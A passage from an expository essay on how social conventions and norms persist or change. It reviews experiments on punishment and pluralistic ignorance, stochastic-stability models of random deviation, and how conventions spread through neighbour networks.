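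Sixteen of the 20 groups eventually followed. Participants switched about once in 14 rounds on average, and many changed only when the rest of the group was about to agree. A person was 53 percentage points more likely to choose an option when all the others had adopted it than when none had. Having chosen it in the previous round added 36 points, and a swing of the whole group towards it added another 31.

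The 36 points probably overstate the effect of habit. Each participant's share of the bonus depended on how often they had chosen the option that finally won. Somebody who had picked A for ten rounds would therefore earn more if A won, which was a good reason to keep choosing it. An experiment that split the bonus equally would remove that motive. Habit and self-interest are just as hard to separate outside the laboratory, since a person who has built a career on one way of working also has something to lose when others abandon it.

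### Punishment can hold almost anything in place

In many groups, people also object when someone leaves a convention, and their objections may do that person more harm than the mismatch. In "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued that punishment can therefore sustain any behavior, whether or not it benefits the group.

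Suppose following a custom leaves each member 2 units worse off a year and does nobody any good, but ignoring it leaves a member 3 units worse off through fines, insults or lost business. Members then do better by following the custom. This comparison doesn't include any benefit from the custom, so the same penalties would support a useful, pointless or harmful rule. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that such pressure can sustain.

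It is hard to explain why anyone punishes, because punishing takes effort and invites trouble. A member who follows the custom but leaves the punishing to others does better than one who does both. Boyd and Richerson proposed that the group also punishes people who fail to punish, people who fail to punish those people, and so on without end. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) accept the logic but say the endless chain "seems like a mathematical trick". They replace it with a mild tendency to copy whatever most people do.

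In their model, people partly copy the majority and partly copy whoever is doing best. Without punishment, the majority must get more than half of the weight if a costly practice is to survive. With punishment, far less will do. If nearly everybody follows the practice, there is hardly anyone to punish, so punishers are barely worse off than people who never punish. The weight that keeps punishment going is then roughly

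(rate of mistakes) × (cost of punishing) / (cost to the person punished)

If people break the rule by mistake one time in 100, and a punisher gives up 1 unit of payoff to take 3 from the rule-breaker, the required weight on following the majority is about 0.003. A barely noticeable tendency to follow the majority is therefore enough to sustain punishment once it is common. The result does little to explain how punishment starts.

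*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would enforce a practice that hurts them all. The experiment put 232 students into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, a student received 30 units of money and could pay up to 20 of them into a common pot. In the harmful version of the game, every unit in the pot returned 0.2 units to each member. A student who paid in 10 got 2 back and gave 2 to each of the other three, so the group lost 2. In half of the groups, members could then spend 1 unit to take 3 away from another member.

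In the harmful version of the game, students paid in an average of 0.7 units a round when nobody could punish and 3.4 when they could. In a neutral version, in which the pot returned what went in, the averages were 1.6 and 5.6. Across the groups with punishment, students who paid in less than their partners lost more than three times as much to penalties as those who paid in more. The extra payments in the harmful version cost each student 10.8 units over the whole game, on top of the cost of the penalties.

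That is clear evidence that people will punish in support of a wasteful practice, though the effect was modest. Each student received 600 units in all, and 3.4 is far below the maximum of 20. The practice was also not arbitrary. Paying in looks generous because it helps the other three, and the students said afterwards that they punished mainly for fairness or to raise contributions. They seem to have applied a rule that works well elsewhere to a case where it did harm. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* similarly suggests that people may be quick to punish selfishness without caring much about departures from a custom as such. If so, reformers have most reason to worry about harmful conventions that look like duties to others.

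Punishing is also riskier outside the laboratory, where the person punished can take revenge. Abbink and colleagues prevented this by giving participants new labels in every round. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) describes a field experiment on encounters between strangers. It found that people punished serious violations no more than minor ones, and worried more about retaliation as the violation got worse. Approval may also help enforce a convention, at less risk. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) reports that wasteful contributions also rose when participants could reward one another.

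In Game 1, a penalty f that A-players impose on every B-player they meet changes the threshold share to (2 + f) / (5 + f). A penalty of 5 raises it from 0.4 to 0.7. No penalty of this kind can raise it to 1, because fewer people are left to impose it as B spreads. To find out whether people face such penalties, researchers can watch two people who both prefer B and know this about each other. The two will use B whenever they deal with each other if they worry only about mismatch, but only in private if they fear punishment.

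### How a convention becomes an obligation

Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms because people reproach anyone who lets them down by breaking one. These complaints give everyone who hears them a second reason to conform, which applies even when breaking the convention would cause no mismatch. Eventually bystanders who have lost nothing complain too, and the group then has a social norm.

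Abbink and colleagues have some evidence for the last part of this sequence. They showed other students the rules of the harmful game and offered them money for guessing how most people would rate each possible contribution. More than half rated paying in nothing as "very inappropriate", although it was the best choice for the group. Thirty of these students also saw the record of a real group that had played with penalties. The more punishment they had seen, the more strongly they condemned paying in nothing. This may mean people infer what is wrong from what others punish. But the groups that punished heavily may also have contributed more, and the students could have been reacting to the contributions instead.

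### Mistaken beliefs about what others want

Sometimes most members of a group privately reject a convention but believe that most of the others accept it, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Each of them then conforms, and the others take this conformity as a sign of approval.

In Saudi Arabia, husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives took a job. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked 500 young married men in Riyadh, in private, whether women should be free to work outside the home, and 87 per cent agreed. They also asked the men to guess how many others in their session had agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low. The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure. Afterwards, each man could either take an online gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service.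 Among the men who had been told the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others.

Three to five months later, 16 per cent of wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent in the other group. For job interviews, the shares were 6 and 1 per cent. There was no clear difference in employment. Since the two groups differed only in what the men had heard, the mistaken belief must have been part of what held them back. It can't have been the only reason, because most of the informed men still took the gift card, and some of them may have had no use for the service.

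The best available test for pluralistic ignorance measures people's private views and their guesses about other people's views, then corrects the guesses of a randomly chosen group. Measuring the gap between guesses and actual views is not enough, because people can be badly wrong about their neighbours and still have other reasons for what they do.

When people punish dissenters, it becomes harder to notice that others also dislike a convention. Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy showed why in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009). In one experiment, participants tasted wine, including a sample spoiled with vinegar, and learned that other tasters had praised it. Many went along with the praise. When a lone dissenter then rated the spoiled wine honestly, participants who had conformed criticised the dissenter in public. A second experiment, in which people judged an academic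 text, had the same result. The researchers argue that people who conform under pressure punish others to look sincere. In a third study, observers did take enforcement as a sign of real conviction.

A harsh public reaction to deviants does not show that anyone believes in the norm. A group with almost no sincere supporters can still punish deviants, and each punishment persuades the other members that support is strong. To find out whether people believe in the norm, an observer has to compare what the same people say about the deviant in public and in private.

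### When a good norm goes bad

A bad norm may persist because no one gains by abandoning it on their own, or because people misjudge what others prefer (pluralistic ignorance). Revealing everyone's preferences should break the norm only in the second case. David Smerdon, Theo Offerman and Uri Gneezy tested these explanations experimentally in *"Everybody's doing it"* (2020).

The participants chose repeatedly between two options. Each option's payoff had a private part, its value to that person, and a social part, which grew with the number of others who chose it. At the start, the option that became the group's norm was also the better one. Its private value then declined until most people would have been better off if the group had moved to the other option.

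A group can keep a norm after everyone would be better off switching together. In an invented example, the social part is worth 4 when everyone else makes the same choice and 0 when nobody does. The new option has a private value of 3, and the old one starts at 5 and loses 1 each period. Each person gets the old option's private value plus 4 if the group stays, and 7 if it moves, so the norm turns bad once the old option's value drops below 3. But a person who leaves alone gets only 3, which is an improvement only once the old option's value drops below −1. For the four periods in between, everybody is worse off than if the group had moved, but nobody gains by leaving first. If the social part were worth only 1, the norm would turn bad at the same moment, but people would start to leave just one period after that.

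As expected, bad norms lasted longer in the experiment when the social part was large. On the main question, the evidence favoured pluralistic ignorance. Groups tended to keep the bad norm when members did not know one another's payoffs, and were much more likely to abandon it when they did. Anonymous communication among members also helped groups abandon it. In an earlier version of the study, Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy reported that smaller groups were more likely to break a bad norm early on, but that group size made no difference in the long run.

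This seems to contradict the minimum-effort experiments, where students knew the payoffs and large groups still failed. The most likely explanation is that the situations differ in how many people must leave before leaving is worthwhile. When a person's payoff rises with each additional partner, a few early leavers can draw in the rest, and people who know that others also want to leave can reasonably expect some to go first. That knowledge helps much less when a single holdout can wipe out the gains from leaving. Most conventions, including those of Games 1 and 2, are closer to the first case. But participants in the bad-norms experiment got their information from a trusted experimenter and faced no punishment, so real groups will often find it harder to leave.

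### Remedies that get in each other's way

If people fear moving alone, they need a reason to expect that others will move too, and talking can give them one. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer cite a second study by Brandts and Cooper in which communication between managers and employees raised effort more effectively than changes in pay did. A bonus also works. In the 2006 experiment, its size made no difference and it did not have to last, presumably because it only had to persuade people that the others would respond. A subsidy for switching costs can also be a single payment, but it has to be large enough to make switching worthwhile. If people stay because they would be punished for leaving, a bonus would have to continue for as long as the punishment did.

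The timing of a change is harder to get right. Fear of mismatch argues for moving everyone on the same day, as Sweden did when it changed sides of the road. Switching costs argue for going slowly, so that young people learn B while their elders keep the A they already know. But a slow change means years of mismatches. If people in Game 1 meet at random and 40 per cent of them use B, the average payoff is

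0.6 × 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

which is well below the 2 that everyone had under the old convention. One way round this is to start small. Roberto Weber found in 2006 that groups playing a minimum-effort game could reach high effort if they began with a few members and grew gradually, provided that newcomers knew how the group had played before. This suits a new firm better than a country that already has millions of A-players.

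People who fear punishment are safest if they can use B unseen, and a reformer might help them by providing private places to do it. But hidden use does not correct other people's beliefs, so those who are waiting for enough partners will go on thinking they have none. As a compromise, the Saudi experiment suggests publishing the share of people who privately favour a change without revealing who they are. If most people sincerely support the old practice, however, the figure will discourage the few who hoped others would join them.

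Reformers can also use punishment. If B-players impose a penalty of 1 on each A-player they meet, the threshold share in Game 1 falls from 0.4 to 0.33. But penalties sustain a convention whether or not it is good, so if B later becomes the worse option, as the norm in the bad-norms experiment did, people will find it harder to leave than if nobody had enforced it.

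## Random deviations and which convention lasts

Nobody in Game 1 gains by being the first to leave A, but in any real population a few people leave it anyway because they forget the custom, come from somewhere else, or want to try something new. They usually do worse and go back. But if enough people left A at about the same time, B would become the better choice for everyone else too, and the whole population would switch. In the early 1990s, economists worked out which convention a population with such random deviations would follow most of the time.

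### Counting the errors

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, study a finite population whose members keep making occasional errors. In a population of 100 people who all meet each other, the state is the number of people using B, from 0 to 100. In each period, each person picks the option that would have done best against the others' choices in the previous period, except that with a small probability ε they pick the other option.

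Without errors, a population in Game 2 would settle permanently on A or B, depending on which side of the 60 per cent threshold it started. Neither convention is permanent once people can err, because enough of them might err at once to push the population across the threshold, however unlikely that is. The population moves back and forth, and over a long enough time it spends a fixed share of periods in each state, wherever it began. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not vanish as ε shrinks towards zero. A game with two options normally has only one such state, and the population spends almost all its time there when errors are rare.

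To find that state, one can count errors. In Game 2, a population at A switches only if about 60 people err in the same period, since with fewer than that A still pays best and everyone returns to it. A population at B switches if about 40 err. If people err independently, the chance of exactly k errors is

C(100, k) × ε^k × (1 − ε)^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 100. There are as many ways to choose 60 people as to choose 40, so dividing the chance of 40 errors by the chance of 60 leaves

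((1 − ε) / ε)^20

With an error rate of 1 in 20, the population is 19^20, or about 4 × 10^25, times as likely to leave B as to leave A, so it spends about that many times as long at A. The inferior convention, A, is therefore stochastically stable. In Game 1 the counts are reversed, with about 40 errors needed to leave A and 60 to leave B, so the better convention is favoured. Risk dominance decides the outcome in both games, because it always takes errors by more than half the population to upset the risk-dominant convention and by less than half to upset its rival.

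### Adaptive play

H. Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) with a different model, which he calls adaptive play. In each period, two people drawn from a large population play the game. Before choosing, each looks at a random sample of k of the last m plays. The state in this model is the record of those m plays, and a convention is a record in which the same equilibrium appears m times in a row.

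Suppose buyers meet sellers in Game 2, the record covers 12 plays, and each person samples four of them. To leave A, three sellers in a row must use B by mistake. A buyer who happens to sample all three then sees B in three of the four plays, above the threshold of 0.6, and chooses B. If several buyers in turn draw such samples, sellers begin to see buyers using B and follow them, until B fills the record. Leaving B takes only two errors, because a sample with two A's makes A the better choice. So A is stochastically stable here as well. But the errors can occur in different periods, as long as all of them are still in the record, and the number needed depends on how many plays each person samples rather than on the number of people.

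Random sampling also helps people begin to coordinate. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) describes a game in which one of two people should give way. If both always consult the full record, and it consists of failures, they reason identically and keep failing forever. If they draw different samples from the record, they can reach different decisions, so that only one gives way.

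However, which convention lasts can depend on how people sample past plays. Bokrantz also describes a variant by Sjaak Hurkens in which a person may draw the same past play several times. A single error can then fill a whole sample and is enough to move people away from either convention, so neither is favoured. Young's link between risk dominance and stochastic stability also fails in some games with more than two options.

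### How long the wait is

Stochastic stability sounds like good news for people stuck at A in Game 1, since B is the convention their population will have nearly all the time in the long run. At an error rate of 1 in 20, these are the average waits before enough people err in the same period:

| Number of people | Errors needed to leave A | Average wait, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 970 |
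| 20 | 8 | 350,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 trillion |
| 100 | 40 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

If a period is a day, 100 people will wait about three trillion times the present age of the universe. Letting them revise their choices one at a time, so that errors can build up, shortens the wait by a factor of only about 20. Raising the error rate to one in five shortens it far more, to about 280,000 days, or 760 years, but a population that errs this often hardly has a settled convention.

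A convention favoured in the long run may therefore not be reached within any relevant time. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) concludes that history largely determines play in large populations where everyone meets everyone, though change can come much faster if people meet only a few neighbours. The best forecast for a large, fully mixed group is that it will keep its current convention.

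The extremely long waits come from assuming that people err independently, but a war or a wave of migration can change what many people do in the same year. A convention that 40 people can upset is more exposed to such shocks than one that takes 60, so the counts still measure how big a disturbance each convention can survive. Estimating how often these shocks happen requires evidence about wars and migration, because the error rate ε covers only independent errors.

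### When error rates vary

The models so far assume that people err equally often under both conventions. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, show that which convention lasts can depend on this assumption. If errors are really experiments, people who are doing well should make fewer of them. In their example, as in Game 2, it takes 40 per cent of the population to upset the better convention, B, and 60 per cent to upset the worse one, A. They let people err at rate ε near A and at the lower rate ε^α near B. In Game 2 the chance of leaving A then shrinks like ε^60 and the chance of leaving B like ε^(40α), so B is favoured once α exceeds 1.5. If people at A err one time in 20, people at B would have to err less than about one time in 90 for B to be favoured.

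A constant ratio between the two error rates would not change which state is stochastically stable. If people at B always erred a fifth as often as people at A, the difference between needing 40 errors and needing 60 would still determine the outcome as both rates approached zero. But real error rates are above zero, and if people at A err 1 time in 20, a ratio of one fifth is enough to favour B among 100 people.

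Bergin and Lipman also prove that a model with errors can favour any convention in which a population could settle without them. If error rates vary suitably from state to state, the population will spend nearly all its time in that convention, even if all the rates are tiny. Adding noise therefore selects no convention by itself, and the prediction depends on where the modeller assumes people err more.

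The best-known reply is from van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*. They assume that people can avoid mistakes by making an effort, and so make more effort when they have more to lose. In Game 2, a mistake at A gives a player 0 instead of 3, while a mistake at B gives 2 instead of 4. Players lose more from mistakes at A, so those mistakes should be rarer, which strengthens the case for A. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) attributes the result to people's attention to losses, not to the effort of avoiding mistakes. Ille, in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, likewise finds that mistakes that depend on losses need not change the prediction, although they can in games that lack a certain symmetry.

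The disagreement is about whether people deviate less when they have more to lose by it or when they are more content with what they have. In Game 2 these imply opposite results. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) cites a laboratory study by Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax that found some support for both. Participants chose the best response 96 per cent of the time and deviated less when they had more to lose, but they also deviated less when the best response was the option they preferred. The reply is therefore plausible but not safe to assume.

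### Copying whoever does best

The result also depends on people working out which action has the highest payoff given what others do, but many people simply copy someone successful. According to Weidenholzer's *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010), Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that such copying can lead a population to the payoff-dominant convention even when it is not risk-dominant.

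Suppose 100 people who all use A in Game 2 meet in 50 random pairs, and afterwards everyone copies whoever earned most. If two people use B by mistake and happen to meet, each earns 4 while everybody else earns at most 3, so the whole population uses B in the next period. At an error rate of 1 in 20, this happens after eight or nine periods on average. Returning to A is much harder because if any two B-users meet, they earn 4 and everyone copies them. Every pair would need someone who uses A by mistake, so at least 50 people would have to make that mistake in the same period.

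That change from a wait longer than the age of the universe depends on a strong assumption, that everybody sees the lucky pair's earnings and copies the pair at once. If only three or four people noticed, they would switch to B, mostly meet A-users, earn nothing and presumably give up. The result also depends on what people copy. Weidenholzer points out that in the original model of Mailath and colleagues, people in effect adopt the option that earned more on average. This brings back risk dominance, because two B-users do well against each other but badly against the other 98 people. Ille, in *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions Under Local Interactions and Imitation*, finds a similar limit when people copy their most successful neighbour. The payoff-dominant convention tends to win if each person deals with few others, but the risk-dominant one becomes more likely as that number grows.

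### Sensible people can be stuck for longer

Belloc and Bowles use random deviation to explain why inferior conventions survive without an elite to defend them. Their model has two classes, such as employers who offer contracts and workers who hold norms about how to treat employers. Their examples are idealised versions of two car makers. At Volkswagen, managers share decisions with a works council and the workforce cooperates. At Fiat, managers give orders and the workers oppose them. Both sides do better at Volkswagen. But a Fiat manager who offered to share decisions with hostile workers would be worse off, and so would a Fiat worker who began cooperating with managers who only gave orders.

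People in this model deviate less when it costs them more. If deviating loses a person Δ, its probability is

1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

where β measures how closely people stick to what pays best. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost never deviate. Game 1 has the payoffs the model needs. Somebody at A loses 2 by deviating, so a β of about 1.47 gives the error rate of 1 in 20.

A higher β means fewer deviations and a longer wait, so people who are better at pursuing their own interests stay longer with a convention that is bad for all of them. Making the better convention more productive shortens the wait, because it lowers the threshold share. Making both more productive can lengthen it. If every payoff in Game 1 doubles, the threshold is still 0.4, but deviating from A now lowers a player's payoff by 4, and the error rate drops from 1 in 20 to 1 in 362. Belloc and Bowles conclude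 that opening a country to trade, which raises the payoffs under both conventions, can delay its escape from the worse one.

Belloc and Bowles also consider people who deviate together. If 100 people act in blocks of ten, such as families or the staff of a workshop, four deviating blocks are enough to leave A in Game 1. The average wait falls from 1.6 × 10^25 periods to 970, the same as for ten people acting separately. Belloc and Bowles suggest that a few big factories, as in St Petersburg in 1917, therefore gave workers a better chance of forcing change than scattered sharecropping would have. The shorter wait is calculated on the assumption that a whole block deviates as often as one person would. That is doubtful if its members must first persuade each other, though even a much lower rate would leave the wait far shorter than for 100 people acting separately.

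### Conventions that favour one class

Random errors have a different effect when a convention suits one side better than the other. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, gives the example of marital property. If husbands own everything, men get 5 and women get 1. If wives own everything, the payoffs are reversed, and under joint ownership both get 3. A couple who cannot agree get nothing. When husbands own everything, women gain by proposing joint ownership once more than a quarter of men do so by error, since 3 × 1/4 equals 1 × 3/4. Displacing joint ownership takes more errors, by at least three eighths of one sex. Joint ownership is therefore stochastically stable, and Young argues more generally that the process favours efficient conventions that leave no class very dissatisfied.

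In this account, husbands' control ends because a quarter of the men propose joint ownership by mistake, even though men lose by the change. The women, who gain from it, only respond. Hwang and colleagues object that unequal conventions have usually fallen because the people they harmed defied them on purpose. In the segregated American South, for instance, Black passengers challenged the rule that sent them to the back of the bus.

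Their own model lets people deviate mainly towards the convention that would be better for their class. Suppose that landlords and tenants can use an unequal contract, which pays a landlord 4 and a tenant 1, or an equal one, which pays 3 each. The unequal contract is not inferior in the strict sense, because landlords prefer it, but it produces 5 in total instead of 6. The payoffs give these thresholds:

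| Change of convention | Share of landlords who must deviate | Share of tenants who must deviate |
|---|---|---|
| From unequal to equal | 1/4 | 4/7 |
| From equal to unequal | 3/4 | 3/7 |

Either class can start a change by itself. With 100 people in each class and purely random errors, about 25 landlords can end the unequal contract, while ending the equal one takes about 43 tenants, so the equal contract is favoured. If people deviate only in their own class's interest, ending the unequal contract takes 58 tenants and ending the equal one takes about 75 landlords, so the equal contract is still favoured. But if there are 200 tenants, ending the unequal contract takes 115 of them, while ending the equal one still takes about 75 landlords, so the unequal and less productive contract becomes stochastically stable. Although nobody in the model free-rides on others' efforts, being numerous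 hurts the tenants because a large group is less likely to have the same fraction of its members deviate by chance at the same time.

Hwang and colleagues use a parameter, ι, to measure how deliberate deviations are. A person deviates towards the contract their class prefers with probability ε and the other way with probability ε^ι, so ι = 1 means purely random errors. With 200 tenants and 100 landlords, the unequal contract is favoured once ι exceeds about 3. If tenants defy that contract one time in 20, for example, landlords would have to abandon it by mistake less than one time in 8,000 for it to be favoured.

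The paper cites an experiment by Wooyoung Lim and Philip Neary as evidence that deviations are directed. Participants departed from the best response 20.85 per cent of the time when it was the option they liked less, but only 2.25 per cent of the time when it was the one they preferred. In the model, those rates imply an ι of about 2.4, which is clearly above 1 but would leave the equal contract favoured in the landlord example however many tenants there were. The figures also don't show that participants were considering their group's interests, since people who were just stubborn about their own favourite would have behaved the same way.

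The tenants' disadvantage depends on the assumption that they decide separately. Hwang and colleagues assume this deliberately, to see what happens without coordination, but acknowledge that real acts of defiance are probably correlated. If the 200 tenants belonged to ten unions of 20 whose members always acted together, six unions could end the unequal contract.

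## How contact with neighbours spreads or blocks a better convention

The enormous waits for B in Game 1 come from assuming that everybody deals with everybody, but most people deal mainly with relatives, colleagues and neighbours. Someone with only two partners has a B-share of 0.5 as soon as one of them switches to B, which is enough to make switching worthwhile in Game 1. A switch by a few people can therefore spread from neighbour to neighbour, though how far it spreads depends on who is connected to whom.

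### How far a few people can carry a convention

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, imagines an infinite population in which each person has a limited number of neighbours and must use one option with all of them. In each period, people choose the best response to what their neighbours did in the previous period, and nobody makes mistakes. A finite group starts with B while everyone else uses A. Members of this group switch back to A if that is their best response. The network's contagion threshold is the largest threshold share p* at which some finite starting group can convert the whole population.

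In a line or a large ring, each person deals with one neighbour on either side. If two adjacent people use B and everyone else uses A, each of the two has a B-partner share of 0.5. In Game 1, B needs a share of only 0.4, so both stay with B. The people on either side of them also have a share of 0.5, so they switch to B, and B gains one person at each end in every period. In Game 2, B needs a share of 0.6, so the two go back to A. A needs only 0.4 in that game, so two neighbouring A-users could convert a whole line of B-users. The contagion threshold of the line is 1/2.

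On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, an A-user at a straight border has one B-neighbour out of four, which is too few for the A-user to switch to B in either game. The B-user across the border has three B-neighbours, which is enough to stay with B in either game. The border therefore stays where it is, and both conventions survive. The grid's contagion threshold is 1/4.

More neighbours can help or hurt, depending on where they are. The following table applies Morris's thresholds to the two games.

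| Network | Contagion threshold | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 2 neighbours | 1/2 | B can take over | A can take over |
| Grid, 4 neighbours | 1/4 | Neither | Neither |
| Grid with diagonals, 8 neighbours | 3/8 | Neither | Neither |
| Grid, everyone up to two steps away, 24 neighbours | 5/12 | B can take over | A can take over |

In the last row, a person at a straight border has 10 of their 24 partners on the other side. That share, about 0.42, is just above the 0.4 required for B in Game 1.

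No network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. Morris's proof counts mixed ties, which connect a B-user to an A-user. In Game 2, a person with four partners switches to B only if at least three of them use it. The switch turns those three mixed ties into B–B ties and creates at most one new mixed tie, so the number of mixed ties falls by at least two. A starting group with 40 ties to A-users can therefore convert at most 20 people, even if nobody ever switches back to A. A convention that is payoff-dominant but not risk-dominant, like B in Game 2, cannot spread this way from a small group on any network.

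Game 1 on the grid is also less deadlocked than the straight border suggests. A rectangular block of B-users holds together because even a corner member has two B-partners out of four, which is enough to keep using B. A rectangular island of A-users surrounded by B-users dissolves because its corner members also have two B-partners and switch, leaving the members next to them with two B-partners as well. Blocks of B-users that come close enough for one person to touch both can merge into a larger rectangle. Morris cites a result by In Ho Lee and Akos Valentinyi suggesting that if a small share of B-users is scattered at random over a very large grid, B, the risk-dominant convention, always wins, although no single finite group could have spread it across the whole grid.

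### Groups that hold out

Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their ties inside it. For example, if four colleagues all work with each other and each has one partner elsewhere, three quarters of each person's ties are inside the group, so it is 0.75-cohesive. If all four use A in Game 1 and everyone outside has moved to B, a colleague who stays with A earns an average of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 per partner, while one who switches alone earns 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Nobody switches, although all four would earn 3 per partner if they switched together.

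A group that uses A will keep it, whatever the rest of the population does, if its cohesion exceeds 1 − p*, which is 0.6 in Game 1 and 0.4 in Game 2. Morris also proves the converse, that if no finite group can convert everybody, sufficiently cohesive groups are always the reason. Cohesion can also protect B. If the four colleagues used B in Game 2 while everyone outside used A, each would have a B-share of 0.75, above the 0.6 needed, and they would keep using B.

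Two conventions can therefore last side by side without anybody being isolated or mistaken. The differences between places may also have a practical origin. In *The Emergence of Local Norms in Networks*, Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2006) simulate doctors who choose between drugs and surgery. Drugs suit older patients and surgery suits younger ones, but neighbouring doctors' choices also influence each doctor. Regions with more old patients settle on drugs, even for the young, and regions with more young patients settle on surgery, even for the old. Identical patients on either side of a border then get different treatments. Burke and colleagues report that data on heart care in Florida fit this pattern rather well. Here, neither convention is better for everyone, and spreading either one everywhere would harm some patients.

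### How fast a better convention spreads

When people occasionally make mistakes, a few errors in the right place can start a change of convention. Ellison compared a ring with a population in which everyone meets everyone. Suppose 100 people on a ring, with two neighbours each, play Game 1 with an error rate of 1 in 20 and all start at A. B begins to spread once two neighbours choose it by mistake in the same period, which happens after about five periods on average. Ignoring later errors, it then takes at most another 50 periods or so to get round the ring. The wait in the fully mixed group of 100 was 1.6 × 10^25 periods. A bigger population hardly changes the result on a ring, because new pairs of B-users keep appearing all along it.

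Weidenholzer adds that Bergin and Lipman's objection about varying error rates is much weaker in a large population where the risk-dominant option spreads by contact. But fast change is not always an improvement, since in Game 2 a ring of B-users would fall back to A just as quickly.

A better convention can spread quickly or extremely slowly among people with the same small number of partners. In *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, Montanari and Saberi (2008) show that change is fast on a ring where everyone deals with the two nearest people on each side, but can be extremely slow on a random network where everyone also has four partners.

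The reason is easiest to see by scoring the ties. In Game 1, give a tie 3 points if both people use B, 2 if both use A and 0 if they differ. Suppose everyone has k ties, and that s people use B and have c ties to A-users between them. The B-users then have (ks − c)/2 ties among themselves, each worth one point more than under A, while each of the c mixed ties has lost two points. Compared with everyone using A, the total score has changed by

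ks/2 − 5c/2

When people revise one at a time and choose their best response, this score never falls. Only errors lower it, so B can spread only if errors carry the population through any dip in the score. On the ring with two neighbours each, a stretch of s B-users always has two mixed ties and changes the score by s − 5. The dip is therefore 4 points deep at the first B-user and gone by the fifth, however long the ring is. On the square grid, the dip along the easiest route reaches 16 points at seven B-users and is gone once B fills a five-by-five block. In a random network, a person's partners seldom know each other, so B-users have many ties to A-users until B has a sizeable share of the population. The dip then deepens as the population grows, and the wait for B to spread grows exponentially with the depth.

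Montanari and Saberi prove this for very rare errors, a fixed network and a risk-dominant new convention. Their slow case includes Game 1 on any large random network where everyone has at least three partners. It also includes some small-world networks, which are grids with extra ties between distant people, if the long ties are common enough. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reports that long ties speed adoption when people sometimes adopt before enough of their partners have. This counts against the advice that might follow from Montanari and Saberi's result, to prefer clustered networks when trying to spread something new.

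Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, also keep the error rate well above zero. As in Belloc and Bowles's model, people deviate less often when they would lose more by it. Suppose that someone whose partners all use A still tries B one time in 20. If the payoff from matching on B is at least 83 per cent higher than from matching on A, the expected time until half the population uses B (giving more weight to people with more partners) stays below a fixed limit, whatever the size or shape of the network. If B's payoff is three times A's, the limit is 55 revisions per person.

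B's payoff in Game 1 is only 50 per cent higher than A's, which is too little at that error rate. By Kreindler and Young's formula, Game 1 qualifies once the initial error rate reaches about 7 per cent, and at 10 per cent the limit is about 63 revisions per person. If people reconsidered once a week, 63 revisions would take a little over a year. Game 2 never qualifies, because B is not risk-dominant in it.

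The two results are compatible because they describe populations with different error rates. When errors are rare, A persists until a cluster of people happens to adopt B by chance. At the error rates in Kreindler and Young's result, so many people are trying B at any moment that the expected number of B-users rises from any minority, and A is no longer stable. These "errors" can also represent ordinary differences in circumstances, such as a week in which someone has a private reason to prefer B. Knowing a real group's network is not enough to tell which result applies to it, so a researcher would also need to measure how often members depart from the local custom when none of their partners has done so.

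### When people copy whoever does best

As in a fully mixed population, copying whoever does best can favour the better convention among neighbours too, even in Game 2.

Suppose that people on a ring deal with their two neighbours and that at least three in a row use B. A B-user between two others earns 4 per partner. A B-user at the end of the stretch earns an average of 2 per partner, 4 from one and 0 from the other. The A-user beside them averages 2.5, from 3 and 2, and A-users further away earn 3. Everyone then copies the highest earner they can see. If people see only the neighbours they deal with, the A-user at the border sees earnings of 2, 2.5 and 3, and keeps A. The last B-user sees a neighbour earning 4 and keeps B, so B doesn't spread. If people can see two places away, the A-user at the border also sees a B-user earning 4, and switches to B. The next A-user does the same one period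 later, and B spreads round the ring.

B spreads more easily here if people can see one step beyond those they deal with. Having more partners makes it harder for B to spread, because a B-user earns 4 only when all of their partners use B. If everyone dealt with two people on each side, the nearest B-user earning 4 would be three places from the border, and people would have to see that far.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, tested how general this is with about 1.12 million simulations of 20 to 60 people on a ring. In their game the better option has a threshold share of about 0.58, close to that of Game 2. The better convention did worse when people dealt with more neighbours or dealt with them more often. It did better when people could observe more of the network, and when the network was large compared with each person's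 neighbourhood. The paper also cites a 2008 theorem by Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer that, on a large class of networks, the payoff-dominant convention wins if people copy the best earner and get information from at least slightly beyond the neighbours they deal with.

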